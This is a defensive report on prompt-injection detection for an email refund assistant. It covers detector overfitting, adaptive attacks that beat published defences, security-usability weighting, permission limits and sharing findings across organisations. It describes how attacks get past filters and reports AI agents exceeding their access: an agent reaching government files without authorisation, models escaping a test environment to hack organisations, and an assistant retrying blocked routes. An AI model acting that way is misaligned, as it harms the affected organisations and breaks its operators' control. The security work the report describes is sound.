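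Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, found that a change of subject can make a detector flag more harmless text or miss more attacks. A simple classifier based on word counts flagged 25.2% of harmless legal texts, while its detection of attacks stayed the same. DistilBERT, a small language model they trained as a detector, caught only 43.5% of attacks in text about code but nearly all attacks in text on other subjects.

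A change of format can matter as much as a change of subject. Liu tested detectors on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline, much like shop A and travel agency B. ProtectAI's second detector flagged 1.2% of ordinary business emails but 66.9% of τ-bench's harmless tool results, which are database records. Those alarms would have stopped 80.3% of the tasks. The Horizon-Labs detector, trained on inputs in the format that agents read, flagged 0.7% of the same results. It also caught every injection when Liu set the threshold for a 1% false positive rate.

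Liu also compared how the detectors ranked on τ-bench and on AgentDojo, using a measure that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.67 for the rankings by false positives but only 0.28 for the rankings by attacks caught. A can therefore use a public agent benchmark to rule out detectors that block too much, but it has to measure detection with attacks on its own assistant.

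Shi and colleagues had the same problem with a classifier that Google had trained to find harmful content. When they used it to detect injections, it flagged 82.1% of harmless cases with Gemini 1.5 Flash and 31.1% with Pro. The harmless emails in this test were spam, which probably resembled the content the classifier had been trained to flag.

### The test suite itself

A's engineers can reduce false alarms by writing harmless emails that resemble attacks and adding them to the training data. Suppose they write 400, train on half and test on the other half. After several rounds, false alarms on the test half fall from 40 to 2. On 200 real customer emails about refunds, they fall only from 36 to 29. The filter has learned how the engineers write harmless emails, which is different from how customers write.

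Shire and Kim observed this pattern in two detectors. Training on harmless prompts that imitate attacks nearly eliminated false alarms on similar prompts. However, a large share of the false alarms on harmless security-related prompts from public collections remained, and adding more training examples of the same kind did not help. Shire and Kim have not tested whether training on examples from the public collections would close the gap.

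One of their detectors had an F1 score above 0.98 on held-out data but flagged about a third of the public prompts. They tried every threshold, with several training runs for the language models, and none kept the F1 score at 0.95 or more while flagging at most 10% of the public prompts. They chose these prompts for being hard to classify, so the one-third figure does not estimate the false positive rate on ordinary traffic.

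A suite can also mislead when all its attacks take the same form. In the Gemini tests, every attack aimed at a single additional tool call. Shi and colleagues think that some of their defences probably overfit to this simple setting and may do worse against attacks that need several calls. If every attack in A's suite consists of one email and one refund, a perfect score is little evidence that the defences would stop an attack spread over a week of emails. Outside testers for the held-out set should therefore be free to choose the form of the attack as well as its wording.

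### Why adaptive attackers are a different problem

An adaptive attacker changes in response to what A's filter does, unlike December mail or a new model, which are only unfamiliar to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that adaptive attackers got past twelve published defences, with success rates above 90% against most of them. Most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

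Failure on unfamiliar data can be measured as an average rate. If A's filter misses 5% of a large and varied set of new attacks, A can expect it to miss about 5% of similar ones, and more varied training data may lower that rate. But an attacker needs only one attack that works, and is more likely to find it by learning from the response to each attempt.

A defence can fail against an adaptive attacker without overfitting. It may perform equally well on old and new attacks and still have a weakness that a determined person can find. Better tests on unfamiliar data will not measure how long finding that weakness would take.

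Gemini 2.5 did much better against attacks refined on an earlier model than against attacks refined on Gemini 2.5 itself. Google had trained it on successful injections. Shi and colleagues then tested it on 1,799 prompts containing attacks refined against Gemini 2.0, using five tools that had not appeared in this training. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. When they refined attacks against Gemini 2.5, the strongest method succeeded 94.6% of the time in a calendar scenario and 53.6% in an email scenario. The two tests used different scenarios, so the gap does not measure the effect of adaptation exactly. Shi and colleagues say that the 18% result alone would have led them to overestimate the model's robustness.

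The training still lowered the attack success rate, which fell from about 89% on Gemini 2.0 to 42% on Gemini 2.5, averaged over three adaptive methods and both scenarios. Adding an instruction not to reveal private information cut the 94.6% success rate to 6.2%, but it could also interfere when a user wants the assistant to share something with a colleague.

Adaptive attacks do not always do better than older ones. Shi and colleagues compared the two in 24 combinations of defence and method on Gemini 2.0, and the older attacks did better in 8. They suspect that some defences are weak but give an automated attacker too little useful feedback. A should therefore keep replaying old attacks after it starts using adaptive ones.

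### What stricter defences cost honest users

Stricter filters block more honest customers, so A needs a way to weigh that harm against the attacks the filters stop. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) propose one in *Gandalf the Red*. They work for Lakera, a security company that runs Gandalf, an online game in which players try to get a password out of a chatbot. In late 2024, over 15,000 players sent more than 279,000 prompts to a version that assigned defences, models and tasks at random. A player who enters the right password has succeeded, so the researchers did not need a judge to label the attacks.

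Their model treats attackers and users as separate groups, each with its own sessions. A session can contain several messages, which lets an attacker learn from earlier answers. The value of a defence is:

V = (1 − λ)Q + λR

Q measures security as the share of attackers who never succeed. R measures usability as the share of legitimate sessions in which the defence blocks nothing. The weight λ runs from 0, where only security counts, to 1, where only usability counts.

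Pfister and colleagues measured R on 1,000 ordinary chatbot prompts and on 60 harmless prompts that they wrote to resemble attacks, such as questions about ciphers. The strictest defence on GPT-4 blocked 1.9% of the ordinary prompts but 26.3% of the attack-like ones. A business has to measure R on its own traffic, because neither set represents its customers' prompts.

#### Narrower tasks

The chatbot had one of three tasks: open conversation, conversation about one topic, or summaries. The table shows how many levels of the game players solved on average:

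| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open conversation | 1.95 | 1.50 | 1.73 |
| One topic only | 1.81 | 1.12 | 1.37 |
| Summaries only | 1.27 | 1.01 | 1.28 |

On all three models, players got less far when the task was narrower. The last level was an exception. Of the players who reached it, 2.9% beat it in open conversation and more than 6% in each of the narrower tasks, possibly because only the better players got that far in the narrower tasks. At A, the result supports limiting the assistant to orders, provided that customers do not need it for other things.

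#### Layered defences

Pfister and colleagues compared three layers: a check for telltale words, a language model that looks for malicious behaviour, and a long system prompt. They re-sent players' final attacks to each layer, except those that a short system prompt had already stopped. All three layers blocked the same attack in only 14.5% of cases, so each caught attacks that others missed.

If any one layer could block a message, the system stopped 87% of these attacks but also 38% of the borderline requests. If all three had to agree, it stopped about 15% of the attacks and 1% of the requests. The researchers also searched for the best combination at each weight:

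| λ | V if any layer can block | V if all must agree | V of the best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

Letting any single layer block a request works better than requiring layers to agree, as long as λ is below about 0.66. Much of the downside came from the word check, which on GPT-4 blocked 26.3% of the borderline requests on its own, as many as all three layers together. The other two layers blocked 3.5% each.

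Counting alarms over a whole session helped too. When the combined defence ended a session after three blocked messages, it stopped 75% of the attackers whose successful attacks had escaped every layer. A could do the same for each sender, though an attacker can open a new email account.

R does not measure damage that occurs without blocking. For example, system prompts designed to protect the password also made ordinary answers shorter and changed their content. The game is also limited because it has a single goal and uses models that are now old.

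#### Choosing λ for shop A

Q and R are rates, so the weight has to reflect how rare attacks are. Multiplying the number of cases on each side by the cost of an error gives:

λ = (legitimate emails × cost of a wrong block) / (legitimate emails × cost of a wrong block + attacks × cost of a missed attack)

If A receives 10,000 legitimate emails and one attack a day, and a wrong block costs $2 and an improper refund $200, λ is 0.99. At that weight, blocking nothing scores 0.99 and blocking only when all three layers agree scores 0.98, so A would do better to let the emails through and monitor refunds. If the attack could expose the customer database at a cost of $50,000, λ would be 0.29, and A should let any single layer block an email. These scores are based on the borderline requests, so they overstate the harm to A's ordinary customers.

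### When a close fit is the better choice

A general defence can miss the attack that matters most to a particular deployment. Suppose somebody sends A a forged notice, in the warehouse's format, saying that a parcel has come back. A filter that looks for instructions to an AI assistant would miss the forgery because the notice contains none. A rule that compares such notices with the warehouse records would catch it, but would be useless to almost anyone else.

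Liu found gaps of this kind in every detector he tested. Even Horizon-Labs, which did best on both agent benchmarks, caught only 37.7% of the injections in BIPIA at a 1% false positive rate. Some developers deliberately fit a detector closely to one application. *CAPTURE* (2025) describes separate detectors for applications about Python programming, films and shares.

A close fit is reasonable if the system seldom changes and misuse would do serious harm. Suppose a local rule takes 20 hours to write and test, and A has to redo the work whenever it changes the assistant. With two changes a year, this takes 40 hours, which is little work to protect a payment tool. With a change every two weeks, it takes 520 hours a year, and a general rule that still works after most changes may be a better use of the time.

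The following invented example compares the two for a security team that has time to build only one:

| | General rule | Local rule |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 40 | 1 |
| Attempts per system | 50 | 200 |
| Attempts that would succeed without the rule | 10%, or 200 in total | 50%, or 100 in total |
| Share of these that the rule catches | 60% | 95% |
| Successes prevented | 120 | 95 |
| False alarms | 4,000 | 20 |

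The general rule prevents 25 more successes and raises 3,980 more false alarms. It is the better choice only if preventing one success is worth raising about 159 false alarms. At $3 per alarm, the average success would have to cost more than about $480. If a false alarm turned away a customer and cost $20, the figure would be about $3,200.

Rewording shifts the choice towards the general rule. Suppose attackers reword their texts, and the general rule now catches 50% while the local one catches 35%. The general rule then prevents 100 successful attacks and the local one prevents 35. At $3 per alarm, the general rule is better once a successful attack costs more than about $184.

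These totals assume that a successful attack costs the same on every system. If it costs $1,000 on the single system and $100 on any of the other 40, the local rule prevents $95,000 of damage. The general rule prevents $12,000, which is also what its alarms would cost. On average, the general rule gives the owner of each of the 40 systems 100 false alarms and prevents three successful attacks, and an owner with little to lose might refuse it.

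### Limits that do not depend on recognising an attack

Filters, warnings and trained models can overfit because they have to recognise something about an attack. Limits on permissions avoid this problem. Suppose A's payment service issues refunds only to the original card, up to the price of the order, and only after the warehouse has received the parcel. Then no email can trigger any other refund, whatever its wording and whichever model processes it.

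Limits on data flow control where information may go and what it may influence. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), which presents permission checks for coding agents, describes several designs:

- Progent applies fixed rules to the name and arguments of every tool call.
- Fides labels data by confidentiality and integrity, and tracks the labels as the data moves through the system.
- PACT checks whether untrusted content has determined an argument that carries authority. At A, the amount of a refund and the card that receives it would be such arguments.
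- CaMeL divides the work between two models and runs it in a special interpreter that enforces permissions.

With these limits, the assistant can do less without help. Suppose A gets 1,000 honest refund requests a month, of which 850 concern returned parcels. The payment service would reject the other 150, which concern parcels that never arrived or broken goods that A does not want back. If employees handle each of these 150 in five minutes, that takes 12.5 hours a month, and the customers have to wait.

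Data-flow limits are harder to apply at A because the email contains the customer's request as well as any attack. If nothing in an email could influence a refund, the assistant could not handle refunds by email. A could use the email only to select one of the sender's own orders and take everything else from its records. Travel agency B can take less from its records, since only the customer knows the new travel dates. B could ask the customer to confirm each change on its website, but this adds a step.

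The limits also don't prevent some harms. An attacker who has returned a parcel might still get a refund that A's policy excludes, such as one for opened cosmetics. The assistant might also make a false promise or reveal an address, since neither involves the payment service. Shi and colleagues therefore recommend combining system-level limits such as CaMeL with model training.

With these limits, A can also make the filter less strict. If a missed attack can cost no more than the price of one returned order, A can raise the filter's threshold and block fewer honest customers.

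## Sharing findings between organisations

A's engineers wrote their record of the second malicious email for their own use. It contains an order number, A's system prompt and the text of an attack that may still work on other assistants. Before they send it to travel agency B, shop C or an exchange, they have to remove what outsiders should not see but leave enough for them to check the claim.

### Preparing a finding for others

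The engineers start by removing customer data and secrets. The attacker may have used a real customer's name, and the log entries around the email can include other people's messages. System prompts and tool results sometimes contain passwords or access keys. If the attack exposed a key, A has to replace it as well as delete it from the record. A keeps the full original in restricted storage so that it can replay the attack itself.

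Removing details can weaken the attack. In A's tests, the email's success rate fell from 60% to 10% without the refund tool's name. The engineers therefore replace the order number with an invented one and the tool's name with a placeholder, which each recipient fills in with the name of its own tool. Then the engineers run the cleaned version 20 times on the test copy, with A's tool name filled in. If it succeeds 11 times, compared with 12 for the original, the cleaning has not noticeably weakened the attack.

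Next, A notifies everyone the attack affects: the customer whose order it used, the payment provider, and the model's provider. They need to hear before the finding circulates more widely so that they have time to act. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* describes a case where notification came late. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian government health statistics portal. OpenAI identified the breach in August and told the government on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, acknowledged that it should have been much faster. He added that some governments want a deep analysis first, while others want to know at once. A can serve both kinds of recipient by sending a short notice immediately and the full record later.

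The shared record keeps the conditions under which A confirmed the attack, including the model version, the entry point, the permissions and the number of runs. A describes its system prompt in one sentence and leaves out the filter's thresholds, which would help an attacker more than a defender.

The engineers then attach a safe test, which replaces the refund with a harmless action that is easy to see in the log, such as adding a label to an order. Models may be less likely to issue a refund than to add a label, so A runs both versions and reports both success rates. Suppose the label version succeeds in 17 of 20 runs. A recipient that gets a similar result knows that its assistant follows instructions in emails, but still has to test refunds with a dummy payment service.

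Finally, the record lists where somebody has tried the attack and gives an expiry date. An empty field could mean either "no tests on C" or "no successes in 20 runs on C", which are very different. After the expiry date, recipients should recheck the finding or stop relying on it. The attack and the rule can have different expiry dates.

| Part of the record | A's internal version | Version for B and C |
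|---|---|---|
| Email | Full text, with a customer's order number | Cleaned text with placeholders, for named contacts only |
| System prompt | Full text | "Handles refund requests that arrive by email" |
| Tool | Internal name and settings | "Issues refunds without human approval" |
| Model | Exact version and reasoning setting | The same |
| Results on A | 12 of 20, or 2 of 20 without the tool name | The same, plus 11 of 20 for the cleaned text |
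| Safe test | None | Adds a label to an order, 17 of 20 on A |
| Results elsewhere | None | "No tests on other deployments" |
| Expiry | Recheck after any change to A | 5 January 2027, or earlier if A withdraws it |

The STIX record described earlier can carry most of these fields.

Shop C has the same tools as A, so it can fill in its tool's name and run the test the same day. Suppose the label version succeeds in 9 of 20 runs and the refund version in 4 of 20. The 95% interval for the refund version's success rate is about 8% to 42%, which is enough for C to require human approval while it works on a fix. C also runs A's rule on 5,000 of its own past emails. If the rule flags 15 legitimate ones, or 0.3%, C may use it for alerts but not for blocking.

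Travel agency B has no refund tool, but it can run the label test if its assistant can label bookings, and it can try A's text rule on its own mail. If B also writes the booking version of the attack, it should record that version separately, with a link to A's finding.

Both companies then send their results back to A. A can replace "no tests on other deployments" with C's figures, so the next recipient gets a better record than C did.

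### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked several organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance days later. On 4 August, the alliance published a draft proposal for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), written by contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members.

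According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), SAFE would collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses, notify affected organisations, look for controls that fail repeatedly, and recommend improvements. Its reviews would cover models, safeguards, tools, runtime environments, monitoring, human operations and supply chains, which together are nearly a full description of a deployment. SAFE could also publish reusable tests, machine-readable policies, detection rules and reference configurations "where appropriate". These would be the most useful outputs for shop C, but the proposal does not commit SAFE to publishing them.

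Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists the events that members would have to report, including an AI system accessing or exploiting another party's system without authorisation, breaching confidential information, or continuing to probe a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. Members would also report certain near misses, and preserve prompts, tool calls, permissions and credentials as evidence. "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so an agent's belief that it was in a simulation would not exempt the event from reporting.

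Cybersecurity Dive and Axios give these deadlines from the draft:

| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notifies affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Notifies customers of a credible data exposure |
| Four business days | Sends SAFE a first confidential report |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Provides an update on repairs |

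A's refund email does not clearly fit the list. The assistant used a tool that A had given it, on A's own system, and revealed nothing confidential. If the same email had made the assistant reveal another customer's address, A would have had to report it. The draft seems to have been written with runaway agents in mind, and much of the everyday prompt injection that shops face could fall outside its mandatory part.

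Nvidia's Justin Boitano told Axios that SAFE is modelled on NASA's aviation safety reporting system, with the software around an agent serving as its flight recorder. But SAFE has no formal safe harbour to protect companies that disclose damaging details about themselves, so a company's lawyers may advise it to report as little as possible. Julien Soriano, also of Nvidia, said there had been "very little pushback", but Nvidia helped write the proposal and is not a neutral source on how it was received.

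SAFE was still a draft in early September, when the alliance moved to the Linux Foundation. Campus Technology's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) described the exchange as proposed, and the alliance's website listed it as a current request for comments. In October, Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reported that the alliance had more than 100 members, with hundreds of other companies waiting for approval. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were not members. The absence of OpenAI and Anthropic matters because their models caused the incidents that preceded the proposal.

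When asked whether SAFE's members would share information with rivals, Nvidia's Mark Weatherford conceded that some will wonder whether sharing is best for their own company, but he pointed to the number of participants. The number of usable findings they submit would be a better measure, but no one can count those until SAFE starts operating.

### Other channels

Some of the absent companies can share findings through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI with a mandate that includes secure information sharing. Its May 2026 workshop slides, which NIST published as *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), list what it shares: vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, threats such as indicators of attacks on models, and dangerous capabilities. The slides don't include figures on how many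 findings members have exchanged or used.

The Forum keeps this sharing separate from mandatory incident reporting, where a company formally notifies a government body. It warns against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties, since companies would then share less, and against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. SAFE's deadline of four business days is short by that standard, although members can correct the first report in later ones.

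Smaller companies need a way to reach several developers at once. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) present FLARE-AI, an open-source system that routes one report to everyone who needs to see it. They built it because people often report a flaw to one company when it affects many. The system would suit a transferable finding such as A's, which concerns C's model provider as much as A's own. At its release in July, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

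A general incident form may not be enough for this purpose. The OECD is developing a common framework for reporting AI incidents, and standards bodies are considering building on it. *When it comes to AI incidents*, published on the OECD's website, warns that the framework lacks information that security teams need. A record that said only "chatbot issued wrong refund" would count as an incident report, but C could not use it to test anything.

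US agencies have started to set out what developers of the most advanced models should do after an incident. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation, including confirming containment before agents resume work and notifying the government. The practices deal with agents that act without instruction, so they offer little to a shop whose assistant followed instructions in a malicious email.

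### Signed public feeds

Organisations that exchange confidential reports need to trust each other. A public feed can reach anyone, but recipients need to know who published it and whether anyone altered it in transit. *Beyond Pattern Matching* includes a "Federated Signed Threat Intelligence" feed among three design patterns drawn from prompt-shield, an open-source prompt injection detector.

"Signed" refers to a digital signature, which is a piece of cryptography and detects no attacks. The feed's detection signatures are its rules. To sign a feed, the publisher's software uses a secret private key and the exact contents of the file to compute a short code. Anyone with the matching public key can check that code. In general, a recipient verifies a signed feed like this:

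1. It gets the public key from a source other than the feed, because somebody who replaced the feed could also replace a key that came with it.
2. It downloads the rules and the digital signature.
3. Its software checks both against the public key. If even one character of the rules has changed, the check fails.
4. It compares the version number and date with those of the last feed. An old feed keeps its valid digital signature, so an attacker could resend it to hide newer rules.
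5. It checks that the publisher has not withdrawn the key, for instance after a theft.

If every check passes, the recipient knows that the holder of the private key signed exactly these rules, but not whether the rules work. The publisher may have made a mistake or, as with the corrupted feeds discussed earlier, accepted bad examples from someone else.

Prompt-shield's own test results show how much a detector's performance can differ between test sets. One of its detectors caught 19 of 20 attacks, but none of 20 new versions written with knowledge of its published rules. Another had a perfect F1 score on a test set built with knowledge of how it worked, but scored 0 on 50 new business documents, 30 of which contained an injection. A digital signature on either detector would have been valid regardless of how well the detector performed.

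With the trained classifier switched off, the full set of prompt-shield detectors did better on those documents, catching 22 of the 30 injections but flagging 2 of the 20 harmless documents. With so few harmless documents, the actual false positive rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 30%.

False alarms also add up in long feeds. Suppose a feed has 300 rules, each of which flags 0.01% of legitimate emails, and the rules err independently. Together, the rules flag 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰, or about 3%, of legitimate emails. At 10,000 legitimate emails a day, that means almost 300 false alarms, although each rule alone would cause only about one. Expiry dates help by removing rules for attacks that nobody uses any more.

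### How much does pooling add?

Jeremiah Fowler, a researcher at Black Hills Information Security, welcomed SAFE in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. He argues that more evidence from more organisations makes new attack patterns easier to identify and reduces duplicated work.

Cybersecurity companies have exchanged findings for years. In *As the Frontier Scales, Shared Intelligence Matters More*, Brown (2026) describes how his company, Trinity Cyber, contributes several thousand indicators of compromise to the Cyber Threat Alliance each week and receives indicators and unpublished research from other members. He finds indicators most valuable when another team connects them to its own observations, and says recipients still have to judge whether the evidence is relevant to them.

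Brown, a member writing on the alliance's website, does not say how many of the indicators were new to recipients or helped to stop an attack. Without those figures, the total of several thousand a week measures only the effort put into sharing. It could include many duplicates, or many indicators of threats that no other member will ever meet.

Overlap is worth measuring because it helps to show how much one organisation misses on its own. Suppose that in one month A records 40 distinct attacks and C records 50, of which 10 appear in both sets. If the two shops were equally exposed to every attack and their sightings were independent, the total number in circulation would be roughly:

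(40 × 50) / 10 = 200

Suppose shop A has seen 40 attacks and shop C has seen 50, with 10 in both sets. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap gives an estimated total of 200 attacks. A has seen only 20% of them, and pooling would double the number it knows about to 80, or 40%. If 36 attacks appeared in both sets instead, the estimated total would be about 56. A would already have seen about 72% of them, and C could add only 14 more.

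The method tends to underestimate the total when both shops attract the same kind of attacker, because the overlap is then larger than chance would produce. The shops also have to agree on what counts as one attack. If A counts every rewording separately and C counts techniques, their figures can't be compared.

The 40 attacks that only C has seen may be of little use to A, because they might depend on C's model or target tools that A lacks. A therefore also needs to know what share of them succeed when it tests them on its own system. If 10 do, sharing has revealed 10 vulnerabilities that A did not know about.

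### When there is nothing to match

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points to a limit of sharing rules. He told Infosecurity Magazine that agent failures are often behavioural and vary from run to run, with "no signature to match and no fix to deploy". Krell supports SAFE because he thinks companies need another place to share patterns of behaviour, since existing channels for software flaws are designed around patches and identifiers.

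His point fits some incidents better than others. The email at A left text that a rule can match, but an agent that finds and uses unsecured access without an attacker's involvement leaves no hostile text. Suppose A's assistant tries to open the staff file store, gets an error, and tries two other routes before giving up. C can't search its mail for that behaviour, but it can check whether its own assistant has the same permissions and write a rule that raises an alarm when an agent keeps trying after a refusal.

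So a rule may still be able to match an action, though not a phrase. C would have to adapt such a rule to its own tools and traffic, just as B would have to adapt any monitoring signals that A could pass to it.

Krell expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because an agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news. They are also the easiest to over-report. If A's assistant gets 200 harmless tool errors a day and A reports each one, members of the exchange will struggle to find the useful reports. A could instead report only repeated attempts to get around a refusal, together with the control that stopped them.

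### The risks of sharing

A shared attack can leak to people who will use it. If A sends the email's text to 100 companies, and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With five recipients, it is about 5%. Secrecy does not protect anyone from the original attacker, who already has the text, but a leak could give it to many other attackers before B and C have fixed their systems.

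A can reduce this risk by sharing the description and the safe test widely but sending the cleaned email only to companies that need it. The safe test still reveals the technique, as does a rule that quotes the attacker's sentence. A may want to hold back such a rule until the model's provider has had time to respond.

Successful sharing also carries a risk, because companies that adopt the same defence will miss the same attacks. Suppose 40 companies each run a different filter that misses 10% of new attacks, and the filters miss different ones. A new attack gets past four of them on average. If all 40 install the same filter, the average is still four, but 10% of new attacks get past all 40 and the rest get past none. An attacker who prepares ten independent attacks has a 65% chance of finding at least one that passes the shared filter, and can then use it against all 40 companies. Real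 filters fall somewhere between these two cases, since vendors often train them on the same public data.

Using several kinds of detector helps. Prompt-shield's full set blocked all 20 inputs that had been adapted to escape one of its detectors. It blocked 14 when its trained classifier was switched off. However, nobody had adapted these inputs to the other detectors, and an attacker can download the whole package and practise attacks on it.

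*Beyond Pattern Matching* assumes an attacker who knows the code and the thresholds but not a deployment's private details, such as its planted secrets. Organisation A can use the same rules as everyone else and still keep its planted orders and refund checks private. An attacker who has practised on a copy of the shared filter would not have encountered those orders and checks before attacking A.
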